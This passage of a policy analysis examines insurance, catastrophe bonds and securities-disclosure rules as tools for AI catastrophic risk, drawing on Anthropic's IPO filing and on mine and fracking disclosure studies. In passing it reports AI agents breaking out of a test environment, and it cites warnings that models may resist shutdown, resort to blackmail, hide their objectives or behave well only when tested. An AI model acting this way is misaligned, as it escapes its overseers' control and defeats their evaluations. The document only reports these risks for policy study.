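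The bonds might affect safety even if they covered little of the loss, because each developer's payment would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. If a good rating reduced the annual payment from 14 to 10 percent of cover, a developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year, too little to pay for $20 million of testing. If five developers equally shared a $5 billion market, each would have $1 billion of cover and save $40 million a year, twice the cost of the testing.

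The index would have to be unbiased. Reti and Weil compare it to a credit rating, which Weil later used to show what goes wrong when companies pay the people who rate them. Investors could avoid this problem by paying for the index themselves. They would also worry about losing money on the bonds just as an AI disaster was driving down their technology shares. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. They also suggest that a failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would itself be a warning about the risk.

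### A government insurer or a backstop

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes a compulsory federal programme for losses that no private insurer could pay. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power, and the government would cover the cost of specified disasters. If experts thought a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the fee would be $100 million. Because the developer would pay before training the model, the fee could discourage a reckless project even if the disaster would leave nobody to sue or compensate.

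The government would estimate risk from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers. Nobody can check their answers against actual disasters, so Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer. Those whose estimate is more common than the group predicted earn a larger payment. In theory, a person who expects most others to be honest then does best by being honest too. A developer would still gain from understating its own risk, so Trout suggests that the government ignore each developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. He would also fine respondents who collude.

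Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. If the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with an equally large model. Trout criticizes the old federal nuclear fee for this fault. He also mentions individual fees, but to set those accurately, outside experts would need to know how each developer worked, which would require something like an AAL-2 audit. The experts might also answer the survey honestly and still reach a wrong consensus. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

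The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which subsidizes projects that several developers support. The standard formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The subsidy addresses the problem of a developer paying the whole cost of research that also helps its rivals, but developers could abuse it by agreeing to support one another's projects.

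A less ambitious option is a federal backstop, in which private insurers would pay the first part of a loss and the government would share the rest, as it does for terrorism under a law passed after the September 11 attacks. That programme covers up to $100 billion a year, and Weil notes that Congress could choose a different figure for AI. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a disaster at any one of them, as owners of nuclear reactors must after a nuclear accident. Either arrangement could make more money available to victims, but $100 billion is small next to the $16 trillion he cites as the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

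A free government backstop would do nothing to encourage testing. Suppose the developer in the testing example has $5 billion in assets and a $2 billion policy, and the government promises to pay the other $43 billion. Testing would save taxpayers an expected $21.5 million a year, slightly more than it costs, but the developer would receive none of that saving. If the government charged the developer the expected cost of its promise, the yearly fee would be $43 million without testing and $21.5 million with it. That discount alone would pay for the tests, as long as the government could verify that the developer had done them.

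## What securities law makes AI companies disclose

A developer that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks in documents that anyone can read, whereas insurers and auditors usually examine developers in confidence. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI has filed a draft confidentially and remains private.

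### What a company must report, and when

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company files its S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 must include risk factors, audited accounts, and a description of the business and its managers. The SEC's rules discourage warnings that could apply to any company and require a short summary if the risk factors run past 15 pages.

SEC staff review a draft and ask questions, but they don't vouch for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI Pushes Toward $1 Trillion IPO, Pitting Wall Street Against Musk* (2026) reports that the review can be confidential if the company publishes the documents at least 15 days before its road show, when managers pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic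 submitted its draft on June 1 and launched its road show on November 10, 15 days after publication. The public had just over three weeks to read about the risks before Anthropic set the share price on November 18.

A listed company must then file a report every quarter and a longer one every year. In these reports, the company updates its risk factors and discusses known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its results. It must also report some events, such as the departure of a chief executive, on Form 8-K within four business days.

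Since December 2023, US securities rules have required public companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can allow more time to report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would probably have to file a report. But the rule covers only events that endanger the company's own systems or data, so the developer might not have to report a model that escaped from a test and broke into someone else's computers. No item on Form 8-K specifically requires a company to report a model's failure on a safety test either. The company could wait for its next quarterly report, and would have to mention the failure there only if it was material or if leaving it out would make another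 statement misleading.

### Weighing a small chance of ruin

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court explained how to judge whether an uncertain event is material. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger when it was. Shareholders who had sold at a lower price before the merger sued. Basic argued that merger talks were not material until the two sides agreed on a price and a structure. The Court rejected that cutoff and held that courts should weigh both the probability of the event and its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. A merger can be material well before it is certain because few events matter more to a company.

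This test is difficult to apply to an AI disaster. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Suppose a company of that size has the model in the testing example, with a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a $50 billion loss. Even if the company had to pay the whole loss, its expected loss would be $50 million a year, or about 0.004 percent of its value. If further testing showed that the chance was 0.2 percent, the danger to the public would double, but the company's expected loss would rise by only another 0.004 percent of its value. A court might well find that test result immaterial.

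Larger disasters do not solve the problem, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. For the shareholders of a $1.3 trillion company, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of at most $13 million. thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment, so the risk of extinction gives an investor little reason to prefer one stock over another.

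The probability is also in dispute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10 percent within the decade, according to The State of AI. At a probability of 10 percent, shareholders' expected loss is $130 billion, which any investor would consider important, but at one in a million it is only $1.3 million.

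The probability of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than that of the merger in *Basic*, because the company's directors knew how far talks had gone and there is no record of past AI catastrophes. But a developer cannot dismiss a worrying result just because the evidence is limited. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports linking a cold remedy to loss of smell could be material even if there were too few to be statistically significant.

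A safety problem is most likely to be material because of its effect on sales. If a model fails a test and the developer must postpone a release worth billions of dollars, investors will want to know, however small the chance of disaster.

### Two ways for investors to sue

Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets investors sue over false or incomplete registration statements, including those that leave out a material fact required by the SEC's rules. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they took reasonable care.

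Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling any security. It covers statements in quarterly reports, interviews and websites as well as registration statements. An investor who sues under the rule must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused the investor's loss. The complaint must also contain facts that strongly suggest this knowledge or recklessness, usually before the investor can demand the company's internal documents. Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not for forecasts made in initial public offerings.

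Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. Suppose its S-1 had said that a safeguard worked when it did not, and the shares fell to $50 once the truth came out.

- Under section 11, someone who paid $83 could claim up to $33 a share. If buyers of all 980 million shares in the offering did so, the total would be about $32 billion, or 40 percent of the money raised.
- Someone who paid $111.50 could also claim at most $33 under section 11, because the Act measures losses from the offering price.
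- Under Rule 10b-5, that second buyer could seek the full $61.50, but only by proving fraud and showing that it caused the whole fall.

The second buyer might not be able to sue under section 11. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court limited these claims to people who can show that their shares were registered under the misleading statement. Existing shareholders usually promise not to sell for several months after an offering, so during that time every share on the market comes from the offering. Anthropic let its existing shareholders sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner, some of them on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). People who bought on the exchange may therefore be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering. Section 11 also doesn't cover Nvidia,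 Microsoft and the other companies that bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Much of what developers write about safety is opinion, such as a belief that their safeguards are adequate. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion. A developer that called its safeguards adequate without mentioning that its own testers disagreed would risk liability.

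### Risks that have already happened, and silence

A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. A federal appeals court let their case go ahead in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding whether such warnings are misleading.

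The same appeals court had ruled against Alphabet in 2021. Alphabet's quarterly reports had said its risk factors had not materially changed, although Google had found a software fault that exposed users' private data on its social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The SEC enforces this principle too. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty after it described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk despite knowing of two intrusions.

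Anthropic had to consider this when it wrote its S-1, because its own agents had broken out of a test environment earlier in the year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the filing warns that AI acting autonomously can have unintended results and cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. Citing real incidents makes the warning harder to attack in court than saying only that models might misbehave. The filing describes catastrophe only as a possibility, which is accurate because none has occurred.

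Saying nothing is legally safer for a company than saying something misleading. Macquarie Infrastructure, which owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, did not discuss in its reports an international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that threatened demand for the oil. Its shares fell about 41 percent in 2018 after it revealed that customers were renting less storage, and investors sued. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, even if SEC rules required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over a half-truth, where the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

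Suppose a listed developer runs ten safety tests and its model fails one badly. Investors probably cannot sue for fraud if the next quarterly report does not mention testing, but they probably can if it says that the model passed nine tests and leaves out the tenth. Even if the report does not mention testing, the SEC could penalize the company if SEC rules required disclosure. Investors could also still sue under section 11 if an S-1 omitted a required fact.

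### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. According to Nolan, the main warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Anthropic acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, says that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The page count is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's managers think the technology is. thezvi, who read the filing closely, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones.

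The filing's verifiable facts are more informative than its general warnings on the same subjects. The table lists the two separately.

| Subject | General warning | More specific disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Models could resist being shut down or cause harm at scale | Recent cybersecurity incidents are an example of unintended results |
| AI that builds AI | Progress could outrun Anthropic's ability to evaluate new models | Models already do a growing share of its research, including safety research |
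| Safety testing | It may get harder to measure how well aligned models are | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives |
| Computing power | Anthropic may be unable to get enough | It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months |
| Control of the company | Shareholders may find it hard to replace directors | The founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors |

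Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines a point at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2, filed a week after the original, added that the company "may imminently meet" that definition. Investors can later check whether this happened. If Anthropic passes the threshold and its next report still says "may", it will be describing something that has already happened as only a possibility, as Facebook did.

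A September draft that Reuters reviewed also called models' ability to recognize when someone is testing them "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all and still be dangerous, so investors have reason to discount any good test results the company reports.

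The draft described safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns, but gave no figure for spending on it. Earlier that month, Anthropic had volunteered elsewhere that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety during a sample week in July. Accounting rules require a company to report its research and development spending, but not to separate out safety research. Investors can therefore learn Anthropic's computing commitments to the nearest $100 million, but not its spending on safety.

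Anthropic tells shareholders that safety may cost them money. It says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. These disclosures would make it hard for an investor who lost money because of a delay to claim that the risk was hidden. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay training its next model, so if that delay is material, a later report should describe it as a fact rather than a possibility.

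### SpaceX, Alphabet and Microsoft

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Risk factors took up 38 of the 277 pages in its filing, or 14 percent, compared with 28 percent in Anthropic's, and those 38 pages also had to cover rockets and satellites. In September, Reuters reported that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction.

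SpaceX disclosed in its filing that its AI unit lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter, more than the whole company's $1.94 billion operating loss, according to Next Wave Wire. Musk would keep 85.1 percent of the votes, so outside shareholders who disliked xAI's approach to safety could not outvote him.

Alphabet and Microsoft have filed reports for decades. Microsoft has warned since 2018 that flaws in its AI or biased data could lead to liability or damage its reputation. Alphabet has warned that AI can raise ethical and legal problems that might hurt its brands and demand for its products. These warnings are mostly about harm to the companies and barely cover catastrophes.

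The difference may partly reflect what each company's managers believe, but materiality also depends on a company's size and its other businesses. A $5 billion loss would equal 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 but only a little over 1 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue of roughly $400 billion. Alphabet also combines the cost of developing its general AI models with other shared expenses. The same accident could therefore be less material at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, and investors would have less information to judge it by.

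### What OpenAI avoids by staying private

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public offering, but said that listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year because of the company's safety and alignment work, and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on November 4 that the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027*).

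OpenAI does not have to reveal its accounts or risk factors until it publishes an S-1. It files no quarterly reports and does not have to tell the SEC about a cyber incident within four days. Section 11 does not apply to the shares it sells privately. OpenAI can also tell some investors more than others. In October, it reportedly told prospective investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and it declined to comment when Reuters asked. A listed company that gave selected investors such a figure would generally have to publish it at the same time.

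Other companies' filings reveal a little about a private developer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counts 999 SEC filings that mentioned Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, while it was still private. Anthropic wrote none of them. Partners such as Amazon disclose contracts and investments that are material to them, but they have little reason to report the results of another company's safety tests.

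Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud in private share sales as well as public ones, and an investor who was lied to can sue. But employees, customers and the public would not normally see what a private company such as OpenAI tells its investors, so they are less likely to notice a false statement.

### The SEC's approach to AI

The SEC has used its existing powers against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a product that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people still had to help with most orders. Three months later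 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. He had allegedly raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

These cases were about what the technology could do and did not involve safety. The closest parallel to a case over an exaggerated safety claim is the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had compromised. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including claims about the company's risk factors, but let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website was false. A developer's published safety framework is a similar document, and investors could argue that they relied on it. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no trial tested the theory.

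In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was sceptical and argued that the existing rules already require companies to disclose material effects of new technology. The recommendation would have given investors more information about how businesses use AI, but the committee did not ask frontier developers to publish evaluation results or safety spending.

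Other changes would reduce what companies report. In September 2025 President Trump called for reports every six months instead of every quarter, and Atkins supported the idea. Under that schedule, if a developer whose fiscal year is the calendar year got an alarming and material test result in January, investors might read about it in August instead of May.

The SEC also made it easier for companies to keep shareholders out of court. In a policy statement on September 17, 2025, it said it would no longer hold up a public offering because the company forces shareholders into arbitration. Arbitration clauses usually prevent shareholders from suing as a group. A shareholder who lost $33 a share on 100 shares would have a $3,300 claim, much less than the cost of an expert witness on AI safety. A 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporate law appears to stop companies incorporated there, including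 Anthropic, from imposing these clauses on federal securities claims.

Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that lets listed companies restrict derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. A company may set a minimum stake of up to 3 percent of its shares for the shareholders bringing such a suit. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. At its offering valuation of about $1.77 trillion, a 3 percent stake would cost about $53 billion.

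## Whether disclosure to investors makes companies safer

A disclosure rule makes a company safer only if the people who write or read the filing act differently as a result. This can happen in four ways, and each needs a different kind of disclosure.

Disclosure rules may force managers to find out things they did not know about their own company. If the SEC required developers to report how often their AI agents accessed computers without permission, a developer that had never counted these incidents would have to start, and its executives would have to certify the number. This works only if the rule requires facts, because a lawyer can write a general warning that agents may misbehave without asking the engineers anything.

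Investors may pay less for a more dangerous developer's shares or charge it more for loans, but only if they can tell it from a safer one. A warning that applies to every developer doesn't help them do that.

Customers may leave, employees may resign and the public may protest. Few of them read securities filings, so they depend on journalists and campaigners to find the facts. They also need to know which company is responsible.

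Finally, shareholders may sue if the company hid a risk that later causes harm, and managers who fear a lawsuit may fix the problem before that happens. But such a lawsuit requires a statement specific enough to be false, such as "our filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests", rather than a general warning that "our safeguards may fail".

### Mine safety records in financial reports

The best evidence comes from American mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by including a mine safety section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. These records list deaths, proposed penalties and serious citations for breaking safety rules. An owner must also file a Form 8-K within four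 business days if inspectors find an imminent danger.

The federal mine inspectorate had published the same information on its website since 2000, so any effect of the new rule came from putting it where investors would see it. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies subject to the rule with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. The study used data from 2002 to 2013 and allowed for lasting differences between mines.

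Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent at the affected mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by about 13 percent. The injury figure includes only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, because miners who are rewarded for a good safety record may not report minor injuries. The affected mines averaged 1.45 such injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. At that rate, a 13 percent reduction would mean about two fewer serious injuries a year at a company with 1,000 miners.

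Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, fell along with serious ones. This is evidence against the possibility that inspectors went easier on listed companies once serious citations had to appear in financial reports, because a lenient inspector would have turned serious citations into minor ones. Public anger after the explosion could also explain the drop, since it may have affected well-known companies more. Christensen and colleagues checked this against a 2006 safety law that also followed a mining disaster but applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to that law in the same way, which makes the financial reports the more likely cause.

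The improvement came with lower productivity at coal mines, where output per hour of work fell by 7.1 percent relative to mines outside the rule. The paper's abstract and a summary, Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, give the productivity loss as 0.9 percent, but in the paper's own calculation that figure is the added labour cost as a share of revenue. The calculation assumes a wage of $25 an hour, four tons of coal per hour and a price of $50 a ton. On those assumptions, a company with 1,000 full-time miners would spend about $3.6 million more a year on labour, or nearly $2 million for each serious injury it avoided. The figure per injury is rough because the injury rate covers all kinds of mines, while the labour cost covers only coal mines. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017),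 also finds fewer citations and injuries and lower productivity.

Investors reacted to the filings. When a company reported an imminent danger on Form 8-K, its shares fell by an average of 0.41 percent relative to the market over two days. Among companies that filed several of these reports, shares fell by an average of 2.02 percent on the first. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $202 million, more than the $152 million in fines that the inspectorate imposed on the whole industry in 2011. Before the rule, when such orders appeared only on the inspectorate's website, share prices hardly moved. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly. According to Chicago Booth, their holdings fell more than twice as much when a company filed a Form 8-K as when the order appeared only on the website.

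The share-price evidence is weaker than the evidence on injuries. The average fall of 0.41 percent is only marginally statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the companies never filed such a report. Managers may have cared as much about embarrassment, or about having to sign off on their safety record every quarter, as about the share price.

Mine records suit this kind of disclosure because outsiders produce them to a common standard. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and they apply the same law everywhere. Investors can therefore compare an owner's citations with those of other owners, or with its own from the year before. They can't make such comparisons with Anthropic's warning, quoted by CBS News, that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail", because it doesn't include how often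 this happens in tests or whether Google's models do it more. Investors who took such warnings at face value might judge a developer more dangerous simply because it was more candid.

### Fracking wells and stolen data

Disclosure can also work through public pressure, without relying on investors. From about 2010, many US states made oil and gas companies disclose where they were fracking (pumping fluid underground to crack rock and release the fuel), who operated each well, and which chemicals the fluid contained. The wells produce salty, toxic wastewater that can spill into streams. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) covers 154,324 wells in 16 states and more than 325,000 water-quality measurements from 2006 to 2019. Because the states adopted their rules at different times, the study could compare areas that had fracking with nearby areas that did not, before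 and after each rule began.

After the rules took effect, concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9 to 14 percent, though the change for bromide, one of the four salts, was generally not statistically significant. Earlier research had found that salt levels near a new well jump three to six months after drilling starts, when the well brings up most of its wastewater. Those jumps became 22 percent smaller. Spills and leaks also became less common. Companies drilled slightly fewer new wells, but the wells they drilled produced as much as before, so most of the improvement came from handling wastewater more carefully.

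Local newspapers wrote more about fracking after the disclosure rules took effect, campaign groups gained volunteers, and protests became more frequent. Water quality improved most in counties that had a local newspaper or an environmental group. It also improved more where listed companies owned more of the wells, which Bonetti and colleagues attribute to the greater scrutiny these companies face.

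This is encouraging for disclosure in general, but the fracking rules gave people facts about their own drinking water and named the company drilling nearby. People do not know in advance whether they would be victims of an AI-assisted pandemic, and they have no local developer to protest against. A developer's employees, its business customers and the towns near its data centres are easier to mobilize, though they may care about different risks.

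The evidence from cybersecurity is less encouraging. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that companies' warnings about cyber risk once helped to predict which companies would be breached. SEC guidance in 2011 then led companies to include such warnings even if they faced little risk, and the warnings became less informative.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that state laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. But people who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, so the companies' security may not have improved. The study also predates the SEC's 2023 rule on reporting cyber incidents, so it does not show how listed companies responded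 to that rule.

### What companies write about AI

Companies now warn investors about AI much more often than they did a few years ago. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business.

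They then read the AI passages of 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology firms. Legal and competitive risks were the most common subjects. The technology companies tended to blame harm to society on others, such as people who misuse their models, and much of the language was generic. None of the 50 disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic did raise the possibility of catastrophe in its S-1, before its November 2026 listing, though thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

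In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 UK annual reports. They called a passage about risk substantive if it explained how the harm could occur and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A statement that the company had set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with EU law by a given date would qualify, but "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" would not.

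In 2025, 41.2 percent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8 percent in 2020, but only 4.3 percent did so substantively. Most of the others named an area of risk without saying how it might cause harm or what the company was doing about it. The 4.3 percent may be slightly low, because Jaworski and Sutton graded each report by its most common type of passage, so one detailed paragraph among several vague ones would not count. The model flagged past harm in only seven reports, and when the researchers read those passages, they found that four of the reports described something that had really happened.

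Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 recorded AI incidents involving companies that report to the SEC. They sorted the incidents and the companies' written warnings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had warned about the relevant type before the incident or did so in its next report.

In half of the cases, the company neither warned of the risk beforehand nor added a warning afterwards. Filings covered the risk in 67 percent of system failures, in which an AI system broke down, made an error or came under attack, but in only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the press. Alphabet had already warned about the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. It had not warned of the kind of harm that occurred when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent,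 and it did not add a warning afterwards.

The share of incidents for which companies' filings contained no warning of the right type fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but the study counts any such warning, however vague. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Where they had already warned of the risk, they left the passage unchanged after 45 percent of incidents and made only general edits after another 44 percent.

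### Whether securities law can protect anyone but investors

These gaps are to be expected, because securities law is meant to protect investors. It requires a company to disclose harm to other people only when the company may have to pay for it. Readers of Alphabet's accounts needed to know about the Turkish news sites only if someone could make Alphabet compensate the sites.

A thorough warning can even help the company, because it provides a defence if shareholders sue, and investors who have read it may already have lowered their valuation. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed that risk. The warning then reduces what the incident costs the company without making the incident less likely. When companies did change their AI products after an incident, regulators, courts or the press had usually pushed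 them to do so. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

One reply is that Congress can use securities filings for other purposes, as it did with mines. The mining rule has no materiality threshold, so an owner must report a serious citation even if no investor would care about it. The European Union goes further. Its sustainability reporting covers a company's effects on other people as well as risks to the company, an approach called double materiality. The EU standards cover ten topics, but none specifically addresses AI.

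Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest making the harm expensive enough for companies that the existing rules would require them to disclose it. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. For Alphabet, that could be about $28 billion, which investors would want to know about. But the fine itself would then deter companies more than having to disclose it would.

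Another reply is that some investors have a financial reason to care about harm that one company does to another. Large pension funds and index funds, sometimes called universal owners, hold shares in most listed companies. If a developer's model shuts down a port, these funds also lose money on the shipping lines and shops that depend on the port.

In the testing example, a developer with $5 billion in assets skips the $20 million of tests because victims would bear most of the $50 billion loss. Investors who owned shares in every listed company would count the losses of all of them. They would want the tests if listed companies, including the developer, stood to lose more than $40 billion of the $50 billion, since halving a 0.1 percent chance of losing $40 billion is worth $20 million a year. Listed companies might lose that much in a cyberattack on banks and ports, but they would not in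 a disaster that mostly killed people or ruined households, because deaths and lost homes are not losses to shareholders.

Universal owners would also struggle to act on their interest. Anthropic's founders hold most of its votes and Elon Musk holds most of SpaceX's, so funds cannot outvote them. An index fund cannot sell the shares in protest either, because it has to hold what the index holds. The same funds also own Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies that profit when developers buy more chips and computing power. A court deciding whether a fact is material would probably not count losses in the rest of an investor's portfolio. These investors could still usefully support a reporting rule, since they would gain from facts that let them compare developers.

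### Facts that AI developers could report

A rule modelled on the mining law would require developers to report a few standard facts, most obviously incidents, whether or not they are material to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a proposal that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, as they already do with material cyberattacks. An annual report could then give the year's total by type and severity, for example how often an agent entered another organization's computers or a user got past a safeguard against biological weapons.

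Incident counts can make developers that monitor more closely look less safe. Suppose one developer monitors everything its agents do and finds 40 break-ins. A rival monitors a representative tenth of its agents' activity and finds eight. The rival probably had about 80, but its report would make it look five times safer. Mines avoid this problem because government inspectors do the counting. To avoid it, AI developers would have to report how much they monitor or let outsiders check the logs. Criminals could also learn from a detailed report how to repeat an attack, and victims' lawyers could use it in court, which gives a developer reason to define incidents narrowly. Developers could leave technical details out of the public version and give them only to the government.

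Developers could also publish audit findings, such as how many serious problems the auditor found and how many the developer had still not fixed after, say, 90 days. Unlike a warning, these figures could be wrong, so a developer that misstated them would risk a lawsuit. Britain's corporate governance code takes a similar approach to companies' internal controls in general. For financial years that began in or after January 2026, it asks boards to declare whether their most important controls worked. Jaworski and Sutton think this could lead to more concrete statements about AI.

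The case against publishing audit findings is that attackers could use a list of unfixed weaknesses to find a way in. Publishing only the number of weaknesses would avoid that, but developers might still become less open with their auditors. The nuclear industry's own inspectors, for example, keep their ratings of plants confidential. Numbers from different auditors also mean little unless the auditors apply the same standard.

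Safety spending would be the easiest fact to add to a company's accounts. Anthropic has already voluntarily disclosed that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power in one sample week. Other developers could report their own share for a whole year, along with the number of people who work on safety.

Spending measures a company's effort, though, not its success. A developer that spent 6 percent of a $10 billion research budget on safety would spend $600 million, while a rival that spent 15 percent of $2 billion would spend half as much, but investors couldn't tell from these figures whose models are safer. Companies could also relabel ordinary product work as safety research, since making a model follow instructions more reliably serves both purposes. Anthropic already publishes its computing commitments, so developers would have a weak argument in objecting that the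 spending figure helps competitors guess their plans. If the definition of safety spending stayed fixed, investors would probably learn more from a sharp fall at one company than from a comparison between companies.

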